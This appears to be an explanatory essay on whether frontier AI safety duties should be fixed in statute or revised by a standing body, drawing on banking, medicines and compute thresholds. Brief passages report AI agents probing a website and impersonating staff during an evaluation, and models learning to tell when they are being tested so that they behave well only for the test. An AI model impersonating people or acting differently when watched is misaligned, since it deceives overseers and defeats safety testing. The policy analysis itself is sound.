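# Standing deliberative bodies versus fixed rules for governing frontier AI risks

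## What the choice is between

Frontier AI regulation covers the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most proposals would require these companies to test their models, limit the most severe risks and report to a government. The proposals differ on how these duties should change as the technology changes. A legislature can write the duties into a statute and amend them itself, or it can set up a permanent body to revise them. Many proposals combine the two.

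Take a single duty: a developer must test a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. As a detailed rule in a statute, it might run like this:

> A developer shall not release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until it has run the tests in Schedule 1. In each test the model shall have one attempt per question and no outside tools. If the model answers more than 20 per cent of the questions correctly, the developer shall not release it.

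As a general standard, it shrinks to a sentence:

> A developer shall take adequate steps to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

A legislature that wanted a permanent committee to keep the duty up to date might write:

> Before releasing a model, a developer shall run the tests that the Frontier Safety Committee currently prescribes. The Committee shall review those tests at least every six months.

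A *rule* specifies the content of a duty in advance, so a developer can read it and know what to do. A *fixed rule* is written into statute and changes only when the legislature amends it. A *standard* states only the aim, here "adequate steps", and the developer, then perhaps a regulator or a judge, works out what it requires when applying it. The committee version relies on *delegation*, in which a legislature gives another body the power to fill in or change legal duties. The committee is a *standing body*, a permanent committee or agency with a mandate to revise the duties repeatedly. Such a body is deliberative if its members weigh the evidence together before they decide.

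Suppose a legislature had passed all three versions at the start of 2024. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning models", which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that within the same few months developers let models use more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. At about that time, capabilities began improving faster on most of Epoch AI's measures, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this exception to recent training not having focused on such restricted conditions.

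The tests in the detailed rule are even narrower. Until the legislature amended the schedule, a developer that kept running them would have obeyed the law, however little it learned from the results about the new models. Under the standard, the developer would have had to ask whether the old tests were still adequate, and might have learned the answer only when a regulator or a court disagreed. The committee could have replaced the tests at its next review if its members had noticed the problem and the companies had not talked them out of acting on it. Such pressure can lead to *capture*, in which a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Companies can also capture a legislature while it drafts the schedule.

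Lawmakers can delegate to a permanent body to different degrees, letting it write binding duties or only advise the people who do. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper on a planned British bill, recommended leaving most technical detail out of primary legislation. "Competent and sufficiently resourced authorities" would decide details such as thresholds, requirements, access to models, evaluation metrics and reporting formats. The paper also opposed turning the government's AI Safety Institute into a regulator, because the institute would lose its standing as a trusted technical body.

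### From statute to company policy

Statutes and committee decisions are two of several instruments that can impose a safety duty. The table lists these instruments from formally hardest to easiest to change.

| Instrument | Who can change it | What a change takes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | A majority for an amending law, often in two chambers | Binding |
| Delegated act (European Union) or agency rule (United States) | The body that holds the delegated power | Usually a draft, a consultation and published reasons; courts can annul the result | Binding, within the limits of the grant |
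| Code of practice | The body that convened the drafters | A new round of drafting, often with the companies at the table | Usually optional, though following it can help a company show that it obeys the statute |
| Guidance | The regulator | A new publication | Not binding; it explains how the regulator reads the law |
| Company policy | The company | A decision by its managers or board | None of its own |

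The order is based on formal procedure and may not hold in practice. A frightened legislature can amend a statute in days, while an agency may spend years on a rule.

Existing measures for frontier developers come from different rows. A January 2026 guide for laboratory staff, listed in *Notes* by METR (an organisation that evaluates frontier models), covers state legislation from California, New York and Illinois alongside the European Union's Code of Practice. A prominent recent example from the bottom row is the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police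 yourselves."

Duties can also move up the table. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. In 2024, the British government planned to write into law promises like those 16 companies had made at a summit in Seoul that year. The companies had promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay within them, and establish procedures for models that exceeded them. The Tony Blair Institute paper called such promises a good starting point but warned that not all of them would translate easily into legal requirements, and advised against copying any existing set into primary legislation.

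One statute can span the whole table. If it requires a company to publish and follow a safety policy, the duty to have a policy belongs in the top row, but the company still controls the policy's content and can rewrite it at will.

### Who decides, and how often

Agency rules are not necessarily more up to date than statutes, because who makes the rules and how often they revise them are separate matters. Without a timetable for revision, an agency can leave its rules unchanged for decades. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted most of its exposure limits for workplace chemicals in the early 1970s and has not changed them since. A legislature that revises on a regular schedule can keep even very technical law up to date. Britain's Parliament passes a Finance Act nearly every year and changes tax law in detail each time.

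The important factor is therefore the *revision cycle*, the time between scheduled reviews of the duties. A legislature can impose a cycle on a committee, as the six-month clause in the example does. It can also impose one on itself through a *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If a committee misses its review, the old tests normally stay in force, but if a deadlocked legislature misses a sunset date, companies are left with no duty.

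### Which models and which risks

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can power many applications. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable of these. Because that definition ranks models against each other, and a law needs a test that can be applied to one model at a time, legislators have usually chosen *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. For the main stage of training, engineers estimate this as roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,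 just over the threshold in the example.

A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, which is a great advantage in a legal trigger. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as frontier models improve. Bommasani and colleagues named Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the frontier models of March 2025. That model scores about 142 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many standard tests. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its OpenAI series, scored 146 a year later. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and they want policymakers to be able to update the values and, if need be, replace the metric. Replacing the metric is a much larger power to delegate than updating its values, because it can change which companies the law covers.

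Three severe risks are at issue. A model might guide someone without expert training through making a biological weapon. It might find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals, banks or power grids run on. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, singles out one route to loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors) without human oversight. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the companies that such duties would bind.

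How likely any of this is remains in dispute, and assessments quickly go out of date. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute paper described the cyber, biological and national-security risks from frontier systems at the time as limited. According to an incident report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, some AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff during an outside evaluation in October 2026, but reached no private data. The incident was small, but it happened during a safety test, so a law that requires testing has to address the risks of the tests themselves.

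Testing for loss of control is also difficult because a model that knows its conduct is being tested can behave well just for the test. In November 2026 Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, whose work METR published, compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) with 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models were getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake. Whoever prescribes the tests will therefore have to keep changing them.

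### How fast the technology moves

How much the revision cycle matters depends on the pace of AI progress. Three measures from late 2026 give a rough idea of that pace, though each has its own weakness.

The capabilities index is the broadest. Epoch AI found that its top score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At that rate, the frontier moves 28 points in a two-year revision cycle, about the distance from GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023, to GPT-5.2, which scored 153 in December 2025. Epoch AI measured this trend before it changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, so later scores may not fit it exactly. High scores also do not guarantee good work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included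 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the index.

Prices have moved faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In one example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Roodman and Bye warn against reading the numbers as exact, and the fall slows as a given level of performance ages, from about 75-fold a year at first to about 5-fold after two years. The figures also cover only the use of a model, not its training. Even so, a dangerous capability that only a wealthy organisation can afford to use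 when a committee sets its tests may be within reach of almost anyone by the next review.

The newest measure is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (November 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

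This is the most striking of the three results and the least certain. The steep line covers less than a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text. As Kaplan points out, loss also does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

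That omission would have mattered a great deal to a lawmaker. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's figures, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index. If a legislature had tied its duties to pretraining loss in 2023, that measure would have barely moved for nearly three years while the models changed greatly. A committee that could only adjust the threshold would have done no better, because it would have needed the power to change the metric and members willing to use that power.

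### Why banks and medicines

No standing body has been revising binding duties for frontier AI long enough to be judged on its record, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Banking and medicines are good candidates because companies in both know more about their products than their regulators do, the products keep changing, and serious harm may appear only after years of use. Both fields also have permanent committees with extensive records. The Basel Committee, which central bank governors set up in 1974, agrees international minimum standards for banks. The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) of the European Medicines Agency has assessed the safety of medicines in the European Union since 2012. The two are useful to compare because the Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until governments adopt them, whereas PRAC works inside a system of binding European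 law. Choosing them introduces some bias, since both have survived, and bodies that governments underfunded or abolished leave thinner records.

Supporters of fixed statutes and supporters of standing bodies disagree on four points that these records can help to test. The first is whether committees change duties sooner than legislatures do (speed). The second is whether industry can influence a permanent body more easily than a legislature (capture). The third is whether new duties are better than the ones they replace, or merely newer (learning). The fourth is who can overrule, ignore or abolish an unelected body (authority).

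## The case for fixed duties in statute

People who want safety duties defined in statute rather than by a committee agree on little else. Some fear that an agency with open-ended powers would stifle the AI industry or favour some companies over others. Others fear that it would gradually yield to the industry through small concessions.

### A regulator with open-ended powers

The policy analyst Dean Ball worries about an overbearing agency. He was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he has since joined OpenAI, so his employer now has a stake in how frontier AI is governed.

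Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central regulator would give every profession threatened by AI a single agency to lobby. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who may lose work to AI, could press the agency to slow it down, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to check whatever an AI system produces. Ball regards weighing such interests as political work, and calls these disputes "the primary function of legislatures rather than bureaucracies." He also doubts that an agency would be capable of the job. He points out that the US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips is underfunded and still runs on old computer systems, even though it has often had support from both parties.

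In 2026 Ball pointed to a US example, President Trump's executive order setting up voluntary testing of frontier models. According to SmarterX's summary of his essay *What Should Be Done*, he argued that the order had turned into a compulsory approval regime and that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes how this can affect a company. Days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the government ordered it to cut off access, citing national security. Anthropic disputed that the technique at issue was dangerous and said that rival models could do the same.

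Ball would have the legislature decide who holds power over developers and on what terms, and leave the technical content, including the tests, to others. Under his 2025 proposal, government-licensed private bodies would certify developers that opt in, and certified developers would get protection from some lawsuits. His 2026 essay called for certified auditors to check each company against its own *safety framework*, the document setting out how it assesses and limits severe risks. Fixing the technical content in statute would fit poorly with another of his worries, which he described to 80,000 Hours as locking in "some suboptimal dynamic". One reader who commented on the essay at Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, shared his dislike of ad hoc decisions but concluded that the country needs an expert agency independent of politics.

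### Red lines

The campaign for AI red lines is motivated by the fear that a regulator will give in to pressure. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable "do-not-cross" limits, and to enforce them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, wanted to prevent irreversible harm rather than wait for a major incident. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) reproduces his statement that if nations cannot agree on what they want from AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do."

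Particle's *Scientists and Nobel Laureates Urge Binding Global AI 'Red Lines' by 2026* lists the proposed prohibitions, which include bans on AI control of nuclear systems, self-replicating AI, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and AI that impersonates people without disclosure. A treaty would bind states, and most states would then have to write the prohibitions into their own law to bind companies.

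The argument against letting a committee revise such limits is that it would weigh risks against benefits. At each review, a company can bring new evidence that a little more risk would bring a large benefit, and it may be right each time. After ten reviews the limit can be far from where it started, although no member ever voted to abandon it. If the harm is irreversible, no later review can correct the mistake. The campaign wants audits and an independent body to implement the agreement, so it does not oppose permanent bodies in general. The independent body could enforce a prohibition without having the power to weaken it.

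### When a rule pays for itself

Deciding the content of a duty in advance takes time and money. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, worked out when the effort is worthwhile. He distinguishes rules from standards only by when their content is decided. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) gives the example of water pollution, where a rule would list the substances a factory may not release and a standard would leave the list to a court.

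A rule costs more to write, because somebody must study the substances first. It costs less to apply, because neither the factory nor the court has to repeat the study. If legal costs are all that matters, the rule is the better buy when

> extra cost of writing the rule < saving per case × number of cases

A "case" here includes every time a company has to find out what the law requires of it, and most of these never reach a court.

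Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs $10 million to prepare and a standard costs $1 million. Applying the standard takes $50,000 of lawyers' and experts' time per case, while applying the rule takes $5,000. The rule saves $45,000 per case, so it recovers its extra $9 million in preparation costs after 200 cases. If 2,000 factories each make one such decision a year for ten years, there are 20,000 cases, and the rule is much cheaper overall.

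Frontier AI has perhaps five developers. If each releases four models a year, and a rule goes out of date after two years, it would apply to only 40 models.

| Industry | Cases before the rule is out of date | Saving per case | Total saving | Extra writing cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 factories | 20,000 | $45,000 | $900 million | $9 million | Rule |
| Five AI developers | 40 | $45,000 | $1.8 million | $9 million | Standard |
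| Five AI developers, costlier cases | 40 | $450,000 | $18 million | $9 million | Rule |

The last row favors the rule again, because working out what "adequate steps" means for a new frontier model could easily cost ten times as much as it does for a drainpipe. But the advantage is small. If the rule went out of date after one year instead of two, the saving would only just cover the cost of writing it.

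Legal fees also matter less than whether people learn the law and change what they do, which is what concerns Kaplow. He describes a complicated set of rules on which roads lorries may use to carry hazardous cargo. Most drivers never read them, but this does no harm because the firms that regularly carry such cargo do. Frontier developers are like those firms in that they have lawyers and would read even a very intricate schedule of tests. A good rule could therefore prevent a disastrous release that a developer might have thought "adequate" under a standard, but a bad rule would lead every developer to run the wrong tests.

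Kaplow's model is no reason to prefer that a legislature write the rules, because tests that a committee prescribes before a release are also rules in his sense. He notes that even a standard can work almost like a rule if everyone knows which government study the court will rely on. The case for *fixed* rules needs a further reason for making their content hard to change.

### The promise that nobody believes

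*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives a reason to prefer fixed rules. In one of its examples, a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain. If it only announces that it will never pay for dams there, people will build anyway, because they know a sensible government will protect the houses once they exist. The government then builds the dams. A law against building there would have prevented both the houses and the dams. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the 2004 economics Nobel Prize called this a time consistency problem.

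The mathematics needs only two periods. Call what companies do in the two periods *x*₁ and *x*₂, the policy in the second period *π*₂, and the total benefit to society *S*. The functions *X*₁ and *X*₂ describe how companies respond to policy. A regulator who waits until the second period treats *x*₁ as settled and chooses *π*₂ so that

> ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

Someone who planned the whole thing in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

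> ∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

A regulator who does the best thing at each moment ends up with a worse result overall, because this approach ignores how the policy companies expect later affects what they do now. The problem disappears only if companies pay no attention to future policy or their present conduct makes no difference. Kydland and Prescott stress that this does not require policymakers to be "stupid or evil", so their argument is separate from any complaint about capture.

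Suppose a regulator promises to halt the release of any model that reaches a dangerous capability level without strong safeguards. In this example, again with invented figures, the safeguards cost $3 billion and reduce the expected harm from release from $8 billion to $1 billion, while a halt would waste $10 billion. If the developer believes the promise, it buys the safeguards, and the total cost to society is $4 billion. If it doesn't, it finishes the model without them, and the regulator must choose between the halt and a release with $8 billion in expected harm. An honest regulator that adds up the costs correctly will allow the release. The developer can predict this, so it never buys the safeguards, and society bears a cost of $8 billion instead of $4 billion.

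American banking law has dealt with a similar problem. Buol and Vaughan (2003) explain in *Rules vs. Discretion* that supervisors once had almost complete discretion over when to close a failing bank. Closing one is expensive, so they had a reason to wait, and bankers who expected them to wait had less reason to keep enough capital. A 1991 statute set capital thresholds below which supervisors must take specified action, but let them keep their discretion above those thresholds.

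Buol and Vaughan do not think a rule is always necessary, because people may believe a regulator without one if it is independent of politics or has a reputation for keeping its word. Discretion is also worth more when the future is hard to predict, and frontier AI is about as hard to predict as anything governments regulate. A new AI committee could be independent from its first day, but it would have to earn a reputation for keeping its word, probably by halting an expensive project.

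A more awkward difficulty for supporters of statutes is that a legislature can break a promise too, and a finished model worth $10 billion would tempt it for the same reasons. To guard against this, Kydland and Prescott wanted changes to the rules to be slow and difficult except in emergencies, and suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules passed by Congress should take effect only after two years. For AI, waiting two years to tighten a duty could be reckless because frontier models change so much in that time. A legislature could apply the delay only to amendments that weaken a duty. It would still have to define an emergency, and companies would first argue that a rival country's new model qualifies.

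### Notice, equal treatment and a public vote

Commitment can also protect companies. Kydland and Prescott suspected that investors in the 1970s were holding back from new oil sources because they expected price controls later. A developer planning a training run similarly benefits from knowing the conditions of release before it spends the money. A statute gives that notice if its wording is clear enough to follow.

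A statute also gives competitors the same duties. When Anthropic complained that rival models could do what Fable 5 did, it was objecting to unequal treatment as much as making a point about safety. Under a written prohibition, the company could have pointed to the text and asked why the government had not applied it to everyone. General wording is a weaker protection in an industry of five companies, though, because a legislature can choose a threshold that happens to cover one company but not another.

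The democratic argument is that elected representatives should decide how much risk the public bears. Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, quotes him making a version of this argument, that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive" and responds to the people's impulses. The red-lines campaign could accept that government should answer to the people, but could hardly accept that it should be reactive, since the campaign wants governments to act before a disaster prompts the public to demand it.

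Finally, a legislature can weaken a statutory duty only by passing an amending law in a public vote, and opponents can find out who voted for it, whereas a committee can soften a duty by accepting a new test method in an annex that only specialists read. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules partly because everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them. Still, a public vote is not always conspicuous. In December 2014 the US Congress used a provision in a spending bill of some 1,600 pages to loosen a restriction on banks' derivatives trading that it had adopted in response to the financial crisis. Opponents noticed and protested loudly, but the bill passed.

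### When the words stop fitting the purpose

The main objection to fixed duties is that a legislature usually cannot write its actual goal into law. It wants models that do not help people to kill, but it writes down something measurable, such as a test score. *Governance misspecification* occurs when a legal rule relies on such a proxy and the proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. A rule can be overinclusive, covering conduct that lawmakers had no reason to restrict, or underinclusive, missing conduct they meant to cover. Some misfit is worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely".

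New technology can quickly widen the misfit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that travelled on an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were never legally in orbit. In 1992 the US Congress, expecting digital tape recorders to become common in homes, passed a law requiring royalties on digital recording devices. The law excluded copies made from computer hard drives, which were the source MP3 players later used. A federal appeals court held that the law did not cover an MP3 player. It accepted that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but said that the wording left it no choice.

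Legislatures can sometimes correct early legal mistakes quickly, although an article in Lawfare draws the general lesson that such mistakes are "not easily corrected". In 2011 Nevada passed a law on driverless cars whose definition also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts how the legislature soon had to repeal and replace it. A safety law that misses a dangerous model may take longer to correct, because it may harm nobody until something goes wrong, whereas an overinclusive law harms people who complain at once.

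Proxies also fail outside statutes, even when officials can revise them. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by the number of operations a machine could theoretically perform per second. The Clinton administration raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, from 195 million operations per second to 85 billion. But by the late 1990s buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer controlled much, however often officials raised it. The government kept the measure until 2006. Training compute thresholds could become ineffective in the same way.

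### Stating the outcome instead

Defenders of statutes can answer that a legislature could prohibit the result it fears directly, instead of using proxies, and leave the wording unchanged for a century. The Sherman Act of 1890, the foundation of American competition law, makes agreements "in restraint of trade" illegal. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, criticizes special laws for new technologies, which he says replace long-standing legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules", but a broad prohibition avoids that brittleness.

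Broad wording turns the rule into a standard, and somebody still has to decide what the words mean. Under the Sherman Act, the courts have done so. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the Act reached only unreasonable restraints of trade, and judges have been working out what is reasonable ever since. Elected legislators still write a duty of this kind, and it can last, but it gives developers much less notice of what is required. It also commits enforcers much less firmly, because an enforcer who wants to let a model through can find that the risk was reasonable. Broad wording can also cover too much. The US law against computer hacking, first passed in 1984, forbids access "without authorization". Prosecutors used it against people who had broken a website's terms of service, until the courts narrowed it.

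Some of the proposed red lines work well as fixed statutory duties. A law against giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons would specify the prohibited act, so inspectors would not need a benchmark to apply it, and better models would not make it obsolete. The same is true of a ban on AI that poses as a human.

Dangerous capabilities are different. "No developer shall release a model that enables a novice to make a biological weapon" states an outcome, and a court could apply it after an attack. By then the victims are dead, and the damages may exceed everything the company owns. To apply the rule before release, someone has to choose a test and a passing score, so the rule again depends on a proxy.

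This weakens the argument from commitment where it is most needed. A promised halt deters a developer only if everyone can see when the condition for it has been met. American bank supervisors have the capital ratio, an imperfect proxy that accountants know how to calculate and dispute. Nobody yet has a measure of dangerous capability that a legislature could write into law and expect to trust in three years. A statute can make the halt compulsory and leave the measurement to a body that keeps its tests current, but whoever controls the tests can then decide, in practice, whether the halt happens.

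## The case for a standing body that revises duties

A legislature that writes a test for dangerous capabilities into law is guessing that the test will still work in three years. Supporters of standing bodies expect the first guess to be wrong fairly often, and they want a permanent institution to find and correct the mistakes. Frequent revision isn't enough, because if the body learns nothing between versions, each new test is as much a guess as the last.

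The European Union's AI Act nearly failed to address general-purpose models. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their uses, which left no obvious place for such models. They took off while the Act was still being negotiated, so legislators could add a clause to cover them. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) argue that the Act might have been largely ineffective against these models if they had taken off after it passed. They complain that policymakers often write a law and then leave it alone for five or ten years, while expert knowledge of AI can go out of date within months.

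### Planning to be wrong

*Planned adaptive regulation* refers to rules made with a plan for revising them. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, looked for it in American health, safety and environmental regulation and found it uncommon. Under their definition, the regulator commits in advance to reassess the rule and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that reassessment. Many laws contain a review clause, but far fewer fund the research needed to make the review worthwhile.

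In 1997, the US Environmental Protection Agency set its first limits on fine particles in the air, which lodge deep in the lungs. The evidence of harm was strong but incomplete, and industry disputed it. The Clean Air Act already required the agency to review such limits every five years with advice from a committee of outside scientists. Congress then funded research into the main uncertainties, and a National Research Council panel advised on what to study first. At the next review, the agency nearly halved the daily limit. It later cut the yearly limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12, and in 2024 to 9.

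The process has not always worked as designed. The agency finished that first review in 2006, four years late. In 2025, under a new president, it asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit.

An AI committee working this way would attach a research plan to every test it prescribed. If it required a test that gives a model one attempt per question, it could also require developers to rerun a sample of the questions with 50 attempts and outside tools, and to report any misuse they find after release. If the extra runs uncovered dangerous abilities that the official test had missed, the committee would know at its next review what to change, instead of having only the companies' opinions and its own to rely on.

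### Letting companies try different methods

Regulators can also learn by comparing what different organisations do. *Learning from Difference* (Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, 2008) describes a pattern in European Union policy called *experimentalist governance*. Central and local bodies agree on a broad goal and ways to measure progress. The local bodies then pursue the goal however they think best. In return, they report their results and submit to review by their peers. Everyone then revises the goals, measures and methods in light of the comparison, and the cycle starts again.

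A European directive of 2000 required member states to bring their rivers and lakes to "good status" by 2015. National experts worked out together what that meant for an Alpine stream or a Baltic lagoon, and each country writes plans for its river basins and revises them every six years. The process produced much better measurements than Europe had before, but many waters missed the deadline. In 2018 the European Environment Agency found that only about 40 per cent of surface waters had reached good ecological status.

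For frontier AI, the goal might be that no model gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. One developer might filter the training data, another might train the model to refuse, and a third might monitor users. The committee would compare the results and require every developer to use the better methods.

Companies in such a scheme have obvious reasons to report selectively. Sabel and Zeitlin's answer is a *penalty default*, a fallback that all parties dislike more than cooperating. A law could forbid the release of any model whose developer had not submitted a full report. Peer review is harder to transfer to AI. River authorities don't compete for customers, but AI developers do, and they guard their methods from each other, so a committee would probably need its own staff to make the comparison.

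### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose starting frontier AI regulation with high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be "safe and secure". These are standards in Kaplow's sense. A few requirements could be specific rules from the start. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how each developer complied, and the government would urgently build up its regulators' staff and expertise. Over time, the regime would probably become more rule-based.

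A principle, such as the duty to find out whether a model is dangerous, might become a rule as follows. In the first year, each developer explains to the regulator how it tests its models. The regulator notices that one company gives its testers a version of the model without safeguards, and that they find problems other companies' testers miss. It asks the other companies why they don't do the same. If they have no good answer, it tells them that testing without this access is inadequate, and it writes the requirement down once the practice is established. By then, at least one company has already shown that the requirement is workable.

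Schuett and colleagues treat the choice between principles and rules as a spectrum and consider nine safety practices separately, including model evaluations and the security of model weights (the files that hold a trained model). A deadline for reporting incidents could be a precise rule from the start, but a duty to test for loss of control might have to stay general for years.

This advice comes with a list of its assumptions, which makes it easier to challenge. It is hard to dispute that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, or that many safety practices are immature. The advice also assumes that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices, but that their incentives differ from the public's. Close oversight is supposed to resolve this tension by letting companies develop the practices while someone else judges them.

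The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. It has some merit, because an inspector who couldn't have designed a good test can still notice that a developer gave its model only one attempt. But a developer can overwhelm an inexperienced inspector with plausible technical justifications. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and they accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions fail. A weak regulator that has to judge what is "adequate" would also struggle to make the kind of threat that Kydland and Prescott wanted companies to believe.

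The regulator's competence therefore matters a great deal, and governments can't develop it quickly. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock make this their main argument for acting early. They want governments to gain the ability to regulate before deciding how strictly to do it. They propose reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government capacity to test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. They say this would impose negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. The plan is attractive to people who disagree about the risks, although opponents of regulation may reasonably suspect that an agency with the power to regulate will eventually use it.

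### How a compute threshold ages

The ageing of a legal definition is easiest to see with training compute. Suppose a statute covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations because, when it passes, that is roughly what it takes to build a model with some worrying capability. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If training efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the compute needed for the same capability after *t* years is

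> 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ

With efficiency tripling every year, the compute needed to build the worrying model after two years is 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer could then build it with a ninth of the statute's compute threshold and owe no duties.

Tripling is a rounded figure. A widely used estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a factor of 2.8 a year, which barely changes the result, but using either end of the range changes it a lot.

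| Years after the law passes | Tripling each year | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |

The estimate is based on models from before the reasoning era and covers only pretraining. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 suggests that progress may be faster now, though larger training runs could account for some of the fall.

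Legislators could respond without creating a committee. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener (2019), in *Adaptive Regulation*, distinguish revision at a regulator's discretion from automatic revision, which follows a formula written into the rule. A statute could cut the threshold to a third of its value every year. A real advantage is that there would be nobody to lobby over each year's cut. But if efficiency doubled every five months, the threshold would be three times too high after two years and nearly ten times too high after four. The formula would also keep adjusting a compute threshold even if compute stopped being the right thing to measure. Reuel and Undheim expect developers to train models to just below a threshold, or to split one model into several products that each stay under it.

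Article 51 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Reuel and Undheim also write that the Act has no provision for revising that number, which is mistaken.

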